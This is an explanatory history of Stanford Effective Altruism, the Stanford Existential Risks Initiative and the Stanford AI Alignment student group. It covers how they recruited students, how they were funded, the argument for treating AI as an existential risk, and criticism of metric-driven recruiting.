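# Stanford Effective Altruism and the AI-risk groups that grew from it

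## What is Stanford Effective Altruism, and how does it recruit students?

Stanford Effective Altruism (Stanford EA) is a student group at Stanford University. Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and movement whose followers use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good. The group helps students do this, mostly through their choice of career. About two-thirds of its members are undergraduates and the rest are graduate students, according to *Stanford Effective Altruism*, its profile on the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum. The university lists the group as a student service organisation in Cardinal Service's *Stanford Effective Altruism*.

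The group matters to arguments about AI because its organisers helped start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) in 2020, and students split off a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment, in 2022. Some critics think groups like this one talked students into worrying about AI, while members tend to think they were convinced by a good argument. Judging between these views requires knowing something about both the argument and how the group found people to hear it.

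### From "the most good" to AI

A student can move from charity to AI in several steps, and can stop at any of them. The first is cause prioritisation, which means comparing whole problems before choosing one to work on. Effective altruists usually ask how big a problem is, how much difference more work would make, and how few people are already working on it.

The next idea is longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. If future people matter, and could vastly outnumber people alive today, then an event that prevented them from ever living would be far worse than the deaths it caused at the time. An existential risk is the risk of such an event, either human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In a 2022 talk to Harvard's EA group, Joe Carlsmith described it as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future. Carlsmith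 worked at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the main funder of these student groups.

The last step is to believe that AI is one of the more likely causes of such an event and that people can reduce the risk by working on it now. Much of that work is called AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Someone who doubts that anyone can influence the far future may stop at an earlier step and focus on malaria or factory farming. A person can also prioritize AI risk without accepting longtermism, since an AI catastrophe within a few decades would kill people alive today.

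In January 2020, Buck Shlegeris, who worked on AI safety, argued for the final step in a talk to Stanford EA's members, published as *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*. Shlegeris began with the version of the argument that had seemed compelling at 15: powerful AI would change the world, nobody knows how to align it, and almost any goal it had would lead it to kill everyone. Shlegeris called this version "suggestive and heuristic" and told the students they should write out every step, with question marks where they had no answer.

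Shlegeris's case for working on AI safety first required artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do all the clever things humans do, to be such a "big deal" that concrete plans for the time after it would be pointless. That would depend partly on its price. If an hour of human-level thinking cost $500,000, not much would change, but at $10 the world would look wildly different. AGI would also have to be plausible within about 50 years and arrive before anything else on the same scale, such as a nuclear war. Shlegeris thought nobody should be working on AI safety if AI were 500 years away and some other upheaval only 20.

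### A small group, then one organiser, then a large group

Stanford EA grew once and nearly collapsed before the later growth that made it well known. Alex Richard, an early member, described the first part of this history in *Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned* (2015). No meeting in the first year drew more than four people. The university took more than two years to approve the group, partly because of its close ties to an outside network called THINK. Kelsey Piper, who commented on Richard's draft along with Michael Dickens and Caroline Ellison, thought university staff feared that outside organisations would use the Stanford name for publicity or fundraising.

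Raymond Arnold announced THINK in August 2012, in *The High Impact Network (THINK)*, with 20 meetups due to start that autumn, so students probably weren't meeting much before then. Approval took more than two years and had come through by July 2015, so they were meeting by the middle of 2013.

By 2015 the group had 20 to 25 regulars and met twice a week. Shlegeris, who went every Sunday that year, remembered weird conversations about weird subjects and little success at attracting new people. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who arrived at Stanford in 2015 planning to become a doctor, stayed on the edge of the group for about three years. In 2022 he told 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice based on EA ideas, that the discussions were stimulating but moved too fast. They also fell on Sunday afternoons, when he had homework due the next day.

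Richard had predicted that the next trouble would come when the original members graduated. Jeyapragasan writes in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021) that by the late 2010s the group effectively had one organiser, Jake McKinnon, and ran only a thinly attended weekly discussion and occasional talks. He counts Stanford among the once successful groups that had "(almost) died". The growth he describes after that was therefore partly a recovery, measured from a low point.

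McKinnon was close to graduating and began looking for successors, discussing EA with newcomers, including Jeyapragasan, over dinner several times a week. In 2019 Jeyapragasan took another member's place at a retreat for organisers, where he heard about the Community Building Grants. "Community building" is the movement's term for recruiting and supporting people who plan their careers around EA. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Community Building Grants* (2019) describes grants that typically ran from $5,000 to $100,000 and went especially to groups that wanted to move from volunteers to full-time paid organisers. Jeyapragasan's grant started that September and paid for 20 hours a week, though he reckons he worked about 40. It replaced the teaching assistantship he had planned for his master's degree.

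He writes that Stanford EA was one of the largest EA groups in the world "within a year", but gives no membership count to compare with those of other groups. In a comment under the post, he corrected the timing, saying that most of the growth came in the second year, 2020–21. The first year had mainly produced five to ten dedicated organisers and the beginnings of SERI. He also acknowledged that he had a salary, lived in the Bay Area and had some luck in his colleagues, advantages that organisers on other campuses could not reproduce by following his post.

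### How a student became an organiser

Recruitment began with heavy advertising. Jeyapragasan wanted everyone at Stanford who might like EA from a one-sentence description to know that the group existed. Organisers emailed every list they could, posted in class social media groups, put up posters and invited friends one by one. When the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, came to speak on the day of a fair for service groups, they advertised at the fair with flyers and cardboard signs. Advertising mattered most at the start of the academic year, because students were still choosing their clubs and friends.

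Those who responded went into an introductory fellowship, a course of weekly readings and discussion. The group based its first one on Harvard's syllabus. Graduates could take a second, more in-depth fellowship, join the organising team, or enter a "sib-fam", which matched them with experienced members. After that came reading groups, an intensive career-planning course and many one-to-one conversations. The last step was to join the board and run all of this for the next intake.

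Members had a default dining hall and time for lunch every day, and some of them lived together. Jeyapragasan thinks the friendships between members explain much of the group's success. Ben Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, replied under the post that he was uneasy about the shared houses because people living in them can lose their friends outside EA.

Jeyapragasan's case for spending so much of a degree recruiting other students was the "multiplier effect". A career lasts about 80,000 hours, so if getting one other person to switch to more useful work takes far less time than that, an organiser can do more good by recruiting than by doing the work directly. His figures allow a rough estimate of the time needed. Forty hours a week for two years is about 4,000 hours, and he credits the group with taking about ten people from knowing little about EA to being set on careers guided by it. That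 is about 400 hours per person, or half of one per cent of a career.

But the estimate makes the argument look stronger than it is. It leaves out the other organisers' hours, and it assumes that the ten will keep to their plans, that their new careers will do as much good as they hope, and that they would not have found EA anyway. Jeyapragasan himself found EA by searching Google for something like "most impactful careers", although it took him three years and McKinnon's encouragement to act on it.

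The pitch focused on careers because that worked better than talking about donations. Mentioning career planning and mentorship seemed to bring in the most sign-ups. Many students have little money, or feel that they do, and talk of giving it away tends to start an argument about how the rich got theirs. Most students are already asking what to do after graduation, and Jeyapragasan thought universities answered that question badly. The wider movement had also turned towards careers. *Responses and Testimonies on EA Growth* describes a shift from "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate, towards a search for talented people. A recruiter who believes that AI safety has money but lacks researchers would value a student's career much more than a student's donations.

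### Small groups and large numbers

Jeyapragasan offers one before-and-after comparison as evidence that the method worked. When Stanford EA first ran its fellowship, 15 to 20 fellows met every week for one big discussion with catered food. One of them got more involved afterwards, largely because of a friendship with an organiser. Jeyapragasan then split the fellows into groups of two to five per organiser and found that groups of three worked best. Attendance rose and more people did the reading. He writes that from then on, 5 to 10 Stanford fellows regularly wanted to do more after the course, and 1 to 3 people became highly engaged organisers each quarter.

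Small groups may well have helped, since they are a good way to make friends and a friendship had won over the one recruit from the big section. But Jeyapragasan gives no total for the later courses, so their recruitment rate can't be compared with the earlier one, which was one in 15 to 20, or 5 to 7 per cent. If 100 Stanford students had taken a later course, 5 to 10 keen graduates would be about the same rate. The earlier rate also comes from a single course. In the terms that followed, the group gained several committed organisers, added courses for graduates of the first one and moved online, and any of these could have produced the extra recruits. Jeyapragasan was also evaluating a change he had made himself.

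Moving online brought Stanford EA its largest numbers. Many organisers elsewhere said that the pandemic had slowed their groups, and some groups stopped altogether. But Jeyapragasan, writing as kuhanj, reported in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too* that by December 2020 the group had about twice as much weekly programming and twice as many active organisers as before the pandemic. Introductory talks drew about 50 students, and graduates of the fellowship started groups of their own, including an introductory reading group on AI safety. However, turnout at the weekly discussions was poor, and many members skipped the one-to-one calls they had signed up for.

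Organisers had also opened the fellowship to anyone in the world, and one term it had 300 participants, which Jeyapragasan remembers as "pretty chaotic". People joined from Brazil, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and groups at other universities helped to run the fellowship, so the figure doesn't measure how many Stanford students the group reached.

Open Philanthropy later recommended a $250,000 grant for Jeyapragasan to visit universities around the United States, support their EA groups and pay their organisers. It lists the grant under building a community of people focused on reducing global catastrophic risk, so it was funding more than general education about doing good.

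### "Factory of impact"

In May 2022 Theo Hawking published *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, an essay about student groups in general rather than Stanford's. Hawking had kept away from the group at university because it was so eager and friendly that it brought religious societies to mind.

The complaint is that if a group measures its success by the number of "highly engaged" members it produces, organisers will get good at producing them and will lose things that nobody counts, such as members who argue back. Hawking imagines two newcomers. Alice disputes the assumptions in the first session, gets thanks but no real answer, and is unimpressed. Bob feels aimless, secretly wants somebody to tell him what to do with his life, and is very impressed. An organiser with a target to meet will spend the next hour with Bob, and over the years the movement will fill up with people like him.

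Hawking calls this model speculative, and the evidence for it is a few stories from friends. Better evidence is hard to get because people who walk out of an introductory talk seldom explain why.

Stanford EA appears to fit the description rather well. Less than a year earlier, Jeyapragasan had advised groups to aim at "optimizing the number of members who are highly engaged", provided those members were also planning careers around doing the most good. Hawking disliked talks read from a script and organisers who log students' conversations in a database without asking. Stanford EA had written a script for a talk and offered it to other groups. It was also setting up a database, though Jeyapragasan describes it as a system of reminders to call people who had drifted away. But Jeyapragasan also wanted members who disagreed with each other and worked out why, and Shlegeris's talk, with its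 question marks and constant interruptions from the audience, was hardly a sales pitch.

When 80,000 Hours asked Jeyapragasan about the essay a few weeks after it appeared, he agreed with much of it. He said that organisers are full-time students, that few have time to read every counterargument before somebody raises it, and that they should admit what they don't know. He preferred a group whose members think hard about how to do the most good, and then do it, to one that says whatever will get people to work on a chosen problem. He still saw nothing wrong with presenting a good argument attractively.

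He also admitted that he had been wrong to neglect Stanford EA's most committed members for the sake of newcomers. Because the problems seemed so important, he had tried to make the group a "factory of impact", with big programmes and as much outreach as it could manage. Giving committed members more attention would not address Hawking's worry about the sceptics who never came back.

A year later, in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), a departing president of Columbia University's EA group used the same image, describing groups like Columbia's as factories for people who care about existential risk. At the end of one introductory fellowship, the president had asked five students to name the most pressing problem. Two said AI safety, though neither had any background in AI. The president steered those two towards conferences and advanced courses and did not follow up with the other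 three. This is an example of what Hawking feared, but it comes from only one campus, and the president suspected that most keen recruits already held views compatible with EA when they arrived. MacAskill replied that AI safety should have its own movement, separate from EA. Stanford students had taken a step in that direction the year before. The dispute over growth continues, and in *My disagreements with CEA’s approach to stewarding EA*, hbesceli (2026) still worries that EA has become more ideological and less interested in the truth.

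### The group in 2026

Stanford EA still broadly follows its old method. Students now start with the Arete Reading Group, which runs for seven weeks, with two hours of reading and an hour of discussion each week. A second reading group, Gravitas, meets over a weekly dinner to discuss emerging technologies and global challenges. Students who want to go further can join a "career accelerator", where they work on their plans together, and the group advertises a project incubator as "coming soon".

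The vocabulary has changed more. In its manifesto, Stanford EA calls its stance "moral ambition", speaks of "high agency", and tells students that this decade may matter more than any before it. Jeyapragasan made fun of "slimy pre-professional clubs" in 2021, but members now call themselves "proactive pre-professionals".

AI comes first in both the manifesto's account of the present moment and its list of six example causes. Biosecurity, global catastrophic risk and long-term institutions are also on the list, so four of the six concern catastrophe or the long-run future. The other two are global health and animal welfare. The members say they choose causes by scale, tractability and neglect, and that they could be wrong. They also write that the group launched EA Virtual Programs, the movement's worldwide online courses. Jeyapragasan made a similar claim in 2021, writing that Stanford EA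 had run all of the first global rounds. In the 2022 interview, however, he called its open fellowship "at least somewhat instrumental" and added that Oxford had done something similar. The members also take credit for founding SERI and incubating MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers.

Stanford EA is short of leaders again. On its *Meet the Team* page, the group asks for new board members because earlier ones have taken leave for career opportunities. The page also has a section on where former members are now, which names Jeyapragasan and Felipe Calero Forero, who has worked on AI policy. The other three entries are still placeholders that read "Alumni Name".

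## How did the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative begin, and what has it done?

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) grew out of a course for first-year students that was the idea of Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school. Luby grew up in Omaha at the site of an air command base that he considered an easy target for Soviet missiles, which got him thinking about human extinction. In the summer of 2017 he wrote to Paul Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science whom Stanford had just hired, and asked whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. The two had never met. Edwards agreed within half an hour, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020).

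Luby and Edwards first taught "Preventing Human Extinction" in spring 2019. They expected 40 students and almost 100 came, according to Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020). The course covered four threats: nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other environmental damage, and AI. It also covered why people find such threats hard to think about. For example, they assigned fiction because people tend to worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and academic papers do little to bring a nuclear winter to mind.

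The spring 2020 syllabus, Edwards and Luby's *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020), gives AI and each of the three other threats two lectures in the first six weeks. Luby gave both AI lectures, although his field is infectious disease. The first covered topics from the risks of narrow systems to the prospects for AGI. The second was about superintelligence, including the worry that people would get few chances to learn from experience with it.

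The reading leaned a bit further towards AI. One of the two required books was Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which is about AI, and the other was Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Students also read a Vox article on killer robots by Kelsey Piper, who had commented on Richard's early history of Stanford EA. A student could therefore come to worry about AI without ever meeting the student group, and Vinjai Vale may have done so. He told Stanford News that the course had led to his interest in AI's technical and regulatory problems.

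### Who founded SERI?

The EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* gives SERI's launch date as 15 May 2020. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies hosted the initiative. SERI planned a speaker series and summer stipends of $7,500 for 10 to 20 undergraduate projects, which Open Philanthropy would pay for.

The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) described the new initiative as an alliance between the local effective altruism community and three university bodies: the Science, Technology and Society programme (which Edwards directed), the Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), and Stanford Global Health.

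Later accounts of SERI's founding tend to emphasize one party. Stanford EA's members write "We founded SERI" in their current manifesto. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a recommendation to donors from about 2021, traces SERI to Luby and Edwards's teaching. SERI's message to those donors names the two professors and no students. A Washington Post story, which also ran in the Anchorage Daily News as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023), reported that Open Philanthropy gave the professors more than $1.5 million "to launch" SERI.

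In December 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 to Stanford University so that Luby and Edwards could build on their course with student research and a speaker series. That plan is very close to what SERI announced five months later, but the grant description mentions neither SERI nor Stanford EA. The $1.5 million came in January 2021, eight months after the launch, so it paid for SERI's growth and can't have funded its launch.

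Luby's memory of how SERI started was vague even in the week it launched. He told The Stanford Daily that the interest in the course had surprised him, that "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" had then got in touch, and that Open Philanthropy had contacted him too. Kuhan Jeyapragasan was then Stanford EA's president. Two days after publishing the article, the Daily updated it to clarify that Jeyapragasan had not linked the professors to Open Philanthropy's money, and that he had designed SERI with others. Luby and Edwards had another possible route to the funder, since both were fellows at CISAC, which Open Philanthropy already supported.

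The students contributed mostly work. SERI that June was made up of about 20 undergraduates, some from the course and some from Stanford EA, and their first job was to design the summer programme. Jeyapragasan claims in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* that his group started SERI and ran most of its programming, but adds that this would have been impossible without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy. His 2021 account fits the dates better than the manifesto does, and his group could fairly say that it co-founded SERI.

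### Who paid for it

According to Open Philanthropy, the January 2021 grant was for two years of student fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support. The date comes from *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* (2021), a record kept by Good Ventures, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's foundation. Faculty support mattered because Edwards had no tenured post at Stanford and depended on grants and gifts. Founders Pledge told its donors that $100,000 a year would cover part of his salary and a similar sum would pay for a postdoctoral researcher.

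Smaller gifts came from people close to the same movement. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists $69,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $56,000 from the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, both for general support. The EA Forum credits the combined $125,000 to the fund, whose role was to run the process that recommended the money. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) lists another $60,000 from EA Funds for general purposes.

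Open Philanthropy funded the summer programmes separately, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that helps university groups with money and logistics. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for stipends in March 2021 and another $400,000 in June 2022 (Open Philanthropy, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, 2022). Sometime after January 2021, it also recommended a $630,000 gift (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative General Support*).

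Together these come to about $3.2 million, all but $185,000 of which came through Open Philanthropy. Founders Pledge's endorsement provides little independent evidence that the money was well spent, because Founders Pledge relied on Open Philanthropy's research and had received grants from it, which it disclosed. Founders Pledge did warn donors that the results would be slow and hard to measure. An undergraduate who becomes interested in existential risk may not be able to act on it for years, and SERI would be only one influence among many.

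### Summer research and conferences

For the first summer programme, which ran remotely for ten weeks, students had to propose a project and find a mentor. Jeyapragasan said he was blown away by the applications, which arrived in large numbers. Some were about nuclear policy or bioengineering, but climate change was the most common topic. AI was not the first applicants' main interest, even if SERI's founders hoped to steer students towards it.

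Jeyapragasan writes that the next year SERI ran a 70-person summer internship on existential risks and longtermism, with help from researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He says SERI ran a large majority of the world's internships of this kind that year, partly because the Oxford institute couldn't run its own. Open Philanthropy's $210,000 would have covered only 28 stipends at the 2020 rate, so either SERI found money elsewhere or many of the interns received less.

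Only some of the work concerned AI. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) features nine projects in *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship*. Two are clearly about AI. One covers China's AI policy, and the other covers inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what agents want from how they behave. A third, on learning to give advice from user feedback, sounds like machine learning, and a fourth, on treaties that could make technology races less risky, may also concern AI. The other five deal with bird flu, engineered microbes, nuclear risk in South Asia, changing ecosystems, and what people could eat if the sun were blocked out. SERI chose these nine to showcase, so the share of AI projects among all 70 interns could be quite different.

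In April 2021 SERI also held an online conference. By Jeyapragasan's count, over 1,000 people from more than 50 countries attended. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States. Students could also join reading groups, including an introductory one on AI safety and one on biosecurity with Cambridge University. Jeyapragasan credits SERI with inspiring similar initiatives at Cambridge and at Harvard and MIT.

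Academic research on AI came later, and it is hard to tell how much of it to credit to SERI. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* describes a partnership with SERI and lists 11 selected works from 2024, six of which have AI or language models in the title. One is about the risk that language models would escalate military and diplomatic crises. Another is about the internal workings of "backdoored" models, which someone has tampered with so that a hidden trigger changes their behaviour. Max Lamparth, an author of three of the six, was a postdoctoral fellow at SERI, CISAC and the Stanford Center for AI Safety, according to Stanford Brainstorm's *People*, so his papers could be credited to any of the three.

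Other SERI projects cover AI as one of several dangers that could trigger one another. SERI's website has its *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, the proceedings of its 2023 and 2024 conferences, and a collection of videos and stories about how humanity might go extinct by 2075.

### How MATS began and left

SERI's largest contribution to AI safety is probably ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars, or MATS, a programme that no longer carries SERI's name. SERI's organisers ran a trial of it in late 2021, with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. They asked the discussion leaders of a Cambridge course on AI safety which participants were most promising, interviewed those people, and paid the ones they chose for ten hours of work a week. For six weeks the scholars worked through Hubinger's reading list. Each then wrote a clearer and fuller version of an existing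 piece of alignment research, usually a blog post.

Hubinger used these write-ups to decide who would go on to two months of original research. The organisers wanted to fill a gap between finishing a reading group and working on alignment as a job. They used "theory" to mean reasoning about alignment from first principles rather than running experiments. Hubinger had been a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund for the round in which it gave SERI its $60,000.

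MATS, which carried SERI's name, soon attracted more money than SERI itself. Open Philanthropy recommended $195,000 for the first round in November 2021. It recommended about $1 million for the second cohort in April 2022, according to its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*, and another $2 million for the third in November 2022. In June 2023 it recommended $1.24 million for the fourth, bringing the total to about $4.5 million in under two years.

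BERI received the grants for the first three cohorts, and a nonprofit called AI Safety Support received the $1.24 million for the fourth, so none of those grants went to Stanford. The scholars did not have to be Stanford students, and MATS was connecting them with alignment researchers in Berkeley, so the program had few ties to the university. When Open Philanthropy recommended its next $2.64 million, it described MATS as a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support and no longer mentioned SERI. The split therefore seems to have come after the June 2023 grants.

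MATS now describes itself as an independent programme. Its chief executive and co-founder, Ryan Kidd, did alignment research for SERI after a physics doctorate in Australia, and another co-founder studied at Stanford. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London and more than 40 staff, over 20 of them research managers who coach the scholars. It has run at least eight rounds, and its scholars now also work on governance, security and interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). One research group, Leap Laboratories, spun out of MATS, and some former scholars have returned to work for the programme. The programme has lasted and grown, though a staff list is poor evidence of the quality of its research.

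Stanford EA's claim to have incubated MATS is reasonable if Jeyapragasan is right that people from the group ran most of SERI's programmes in 2021. But the first mentor, the recruits and the money came from outside the group.

### SERI in 2025 and 2026

SERI has kept its original mix of risks. Its 2025 symposium covered AI, climate change, biosecurity and nuclear threats, according to Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (2025), and the next one, on 3 April 2026, covered the same four. According to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* (2026), Russell opened the day and Gottemoeller spoke in the next session. Both had spoken at the first conference five years earlier. Of the eight sessions between the opening and closing remarks, two had AI in the title, one on geopolitics and one on its effects on society. Two more were about biodefence, one was about energy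 and the environment, and most of the rest were about weapons and strategic risks. In-person places filled up beforehand, but people could still register to watch online.

The summer programme also still runs. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship* (2026) offers ten weeks of full-time research on campus with a mentor and a stipend of $8,000, which is $500 more than in 2020. The fellowship is open to Stanford undergraduates and master's students, and the university's system showed 164 active applications. That is a lot for one summer programme, although the figure doesn't show how many applicants wanted to work on AI.

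Faculty lead SERI now. Stanford University's *Our People* still lists Luby and Edwards as co-directors, and CISAC takes the fellowship applications and hosts the symposium. Students may well help behind the scenes, but Jeyapragasan's description of a mostly student-run programme is out of date. The speakers at the 2026 symposium came from universities, policy institutes and companies. Luby helped close the day, and the clubs had tables at lunch.

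## Why did students set up Stanford AI Alignment, and what does it teach?

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) is a student group that prepares people for careers in AI safety. Stanford EA's organisers decided to split it off in spring 2022, after AI had taken up more and more of their programme over the previous year.

Stanford EA had already run a seminar series on AI. It brought nine researchers to campus between April and August, including Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes of OpenAI and Jan Leike of DeepMind. The talks were mostly short and technical, and the "final exam" was a group strategy exercise.

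The events of 2021–22 were more sociable. Gabriel Mukobi, the student who drew up the plans for SAIA, writes that organisers invited more guests from the AI field to the group's open Monday dinners and held a party to binge-watch Rob Miles's AI safety videos. They spent a weekend on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it actually knows. They also ran, by his count, one and a half alignment retreats and, in the spring, a reading group.

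### Why the organisers split the group

When organisers emailed campus lists about a dinner with an alignment speaker, many strangers came. Some had heard of Stanford EA's introductory fellowship and decided not to apply. Mukobi concluded that EA outreach was missing students who would be interested in AI. He thought people could work on alignment without an "EA mindset", and that some good candidates disliked things about EA.

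Some members complained that Stanford EA seemed to be only about AI. Moving the AI events into a new group would let Stanford EA go back to comparing causes and let the new group recruit without the EA label.

Mukobi also noticed that members who had read enough to think AI was the most pressing problem often felt they lacked the skills or opportunities to do anything about it. A new name would not fix that, so he proposed a much larger organisation than his fellow organisers had first planned.

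The dinners are decent evidence that the EA label, or at least the EA fellowship, put some people off. But a free dinner with a visiting researcher is also a much smaller commitment for a student than weeks of reading, and Mukobi doesn't say how many of the strangers came back.

### From soil to branches

Mukobi published his plan in the summer of 2022. He credited much of it to organisers at Georgia Tech and Harvard, and said he was moderately confident in it because parts were untested. He used "alignment" to cover governance and strategy as well as technical work. The word also distinguished the group from the Stanford Center for AI Safety, a university research centre whose work includes formal methods, which use precise mathematics to check that a system is safe.

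A student would hear about SAIA from a mass email, another club or an announcement at the start of a class, ideally in the first days of term, before their schedule filled up. They would go to an hour-long introduction with free food and books. There they would watch a talk of about 20 minutes, discuss a few questions, and leave a name and email address if they wanted to continue.

The roots were a reading group to bring students into AI safety. Most students would take the technical course in AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that Richard Ngo compiled for people from many backgrounds. Public policy students could take a governance version. Each student would write a question beside their name in a shared spreadsheet, so the rest of the group could see who had done the reading. Mukobi expected many to drop out after learning that they didn't want to work in AI safety, and he was happy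 with that. But he didn't want to lose promising students because they were bored, busy or felt they didn't belong.

Those who finished, were still interested and seemed promising to the organisers would become core members and enter the pipeline. Each would choose a track, such as research, engineering, governance or recruiting, and meet one-to-one with an organiser or a professional between once a week and once a month. At weekly coworking sessions, members would tell the group their goals and then work on them. They could also form study groups around Stanford classes, attend invitation-only retreats and start doing real work, such as running experiments or writing clearer explanations of existing research.

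Students who left for jobs or summer posts formed the network. They would come back as mentors or guest speakers, or pass on job openings.

Mukobi mainly measured success by the number of students who went into useful alignment careers because of the group. He thought maximising this number alone was probably a bad strategy, and Theo Hawking made the same complaint about EA groups that count their highly engaged members. Mukobi therefore also wanted to judge how skilled the graduates were, how strong the community was and what the rest of the university thought of it.

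### Ten hours a week

Mukobi estimated that an organiser working ten hours a week could lead two reading groups of eight students (4 hours), hold five half-hour one-to-one meetings (2.5 hours) and run one event (3.5 hours). That would support 16 readers and 5 core members, so four organisers could support 64 readers and 20 core members.

This multiplication treats each organiser as running a separate club, so four organisers would put on four events a week, probably more than a student group needs. If they shared one event, they would save 10.5 hours, enough for another 21 one-to-one meetings. But Kuhan Jeyapragasan had found at Stanford EA that discussion groups of three worked best, and with groups that small, the same four organisers could take only 24 readers. The ten hours also exclude most of the recruiting, which Mukobi expected organisers to do before term began.

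SAIA would also run out of places for core members. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, organisers of another campus group estimate that fewer than 20 per cent of those who take their introductory course become engaged members. At that rate, 64 readers would produce at most 12 new core members a term, and the 20 places would be full by the end of the second term. SAIA would then need some new members to become organisers, or would have to see members less often.

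### Does a wider search find better people?

Some people think alignment needs a few exceptional researchers rather than many good ones, which would make mass recruitment seem like a waste of time. Mukobi replied that a wider search would also find more of the exceptional people. He thought many of them never heard about alignment and went into finance, technology or consulting instead.

Suppose one student in 100 could do outstanding work. A course with 20 randomly chosen students would have an 18 per cent chance of including at least one, while a course with 100 would have a 63 per cent chance. The argument assumes that the extra 80 students are about as promising as the first 20, but the most capable and curious students may be the first to sign up. It also assumes that the organisers can notice the exceptional student among the other 99 and, as Mukobi acknowledged, that some exceptional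 people are unlikely to discover the field on their own.

The strangers at the Monday dinners are weak evidence for the last assumption, since Stanford EA had not reached them, but they could have been ordinary students. Organisers elsewhere have had more luck searching widely at first and then quickly becoming selective. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a summary of advice from organisers at 13 university groups, strongly recommends mass emails. It also recommends accepting fewer than half of applicants to introductory courses when the pool is large enough. Organisers at a workshop supported that policy by nine votes to two. In *Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* (2022), the Harvard and MIT groups credited outreach aimed at the most promising technical students, including those taking advanced computer science and mathematics classes.

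Mukobi's plan was also selective, but organisers would choose among the students only after the reading group. His sign-up form asked for little more than a name and email address. Selecting later gives late starters a chance to show their ability, but it also uses many hours on people who will leave, and hours are the scarce resource in his own staffing estimate.

He also favoured recruiting widely because governance, security and operations needed people too, and because the whole field might have room for many more by the time a first-year student graduated. The last reason holds only if the field can wait four years. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* advises organisers who expect powerful AI soon to put graduate students and skilled researchers first, because they could have a meaningful impact within two or three years, which would make even talented first-year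 undergraduates a lower priority.

### What if half of them build AI instead?

A group that tells students how powerful AI could become might inspire some of them to build it. Mukobi hoped to prevent this by offering training only to students who cared about safety, and by discussing the risks of particular jobs in one-to-one meetings. But he argued that SAIA would do good even if it produced as many "capabilities" researchers, who make AI more powerful, as safety researchers.

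For this to be true, one more safety researcher has to do more good than one more capabilities researcher does harm. Mukobi gave two reasons to think so. First, many more people already work on capabilities, so another one makes less difference, and only a small fraction of capabilities research is good enough to make AGI arrive sooner. Second, safety was neglected and still had easy problems to solve. If 100 people worked on safety and 10,000 on capabilities, for example, one recruit would increase the number of safety researchers by 1 per cent, but the number of capabilities researchers by only 0.01 per cent.

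I'd be tempted to stop there if researchers were interchangeable, but Mukobi's argument for wide recruitment assumes that they aren't.

He expected a few exceptional people to matter far more than the rest. If that is also true of capabilities research, one brilliant recruit who ends up working on capabilities could do a great deal of harm, even though the average capabilities researcher has a small effect. The argument also depends on safety research not speeding up AI as a side effect.

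The argument is most convincing when applied to students who would have gone into AI anyway, because if SAIA turns half of them towards safety and the other half carry on as planned, it has done little harm. The argument is least convincing for students who had no interest in AI until SAIA told them that AI could transform the world within their lifetimes.

### The first year

In September 2022 Mukobi emailed Stanford's student lists to advertise a student-led, for-credit seminar on AI safety. He warned of human extinction but did not mention EA or longtermism, according to the Washington Post story in the Anchorage Daily News. By spring 2023 SAIA had begun a second set of introductory and intermediate discussions, and 100 students had completed them when the story ran in July 2023.

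If those 100 came from two rounds, SAIA averaged 50 students a round, which is a lot for a new group and not far below the 64 in Mukobi's estimate for four organisers. But the total doesn't show how many students changed their career plans, which Mukobi most wanted to measure. At the University of British Columbia, organisers hoped to get one to three students excited, and more than 50 took part in their programmes in the first year. In *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, they judged, on little evidence, that the effect on careers was "significant but not huge".

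In a note he added to his plan in June 2023, Mukobi called the first year quite successful but said that SAIA had "diverged significantly" from some of what he had written. The changes may have included the course credit, which the plan doesn't mention, and the intermediate discussions, since the plan had core members spending their time on coworking and one-to-one meetings instead of a second course.

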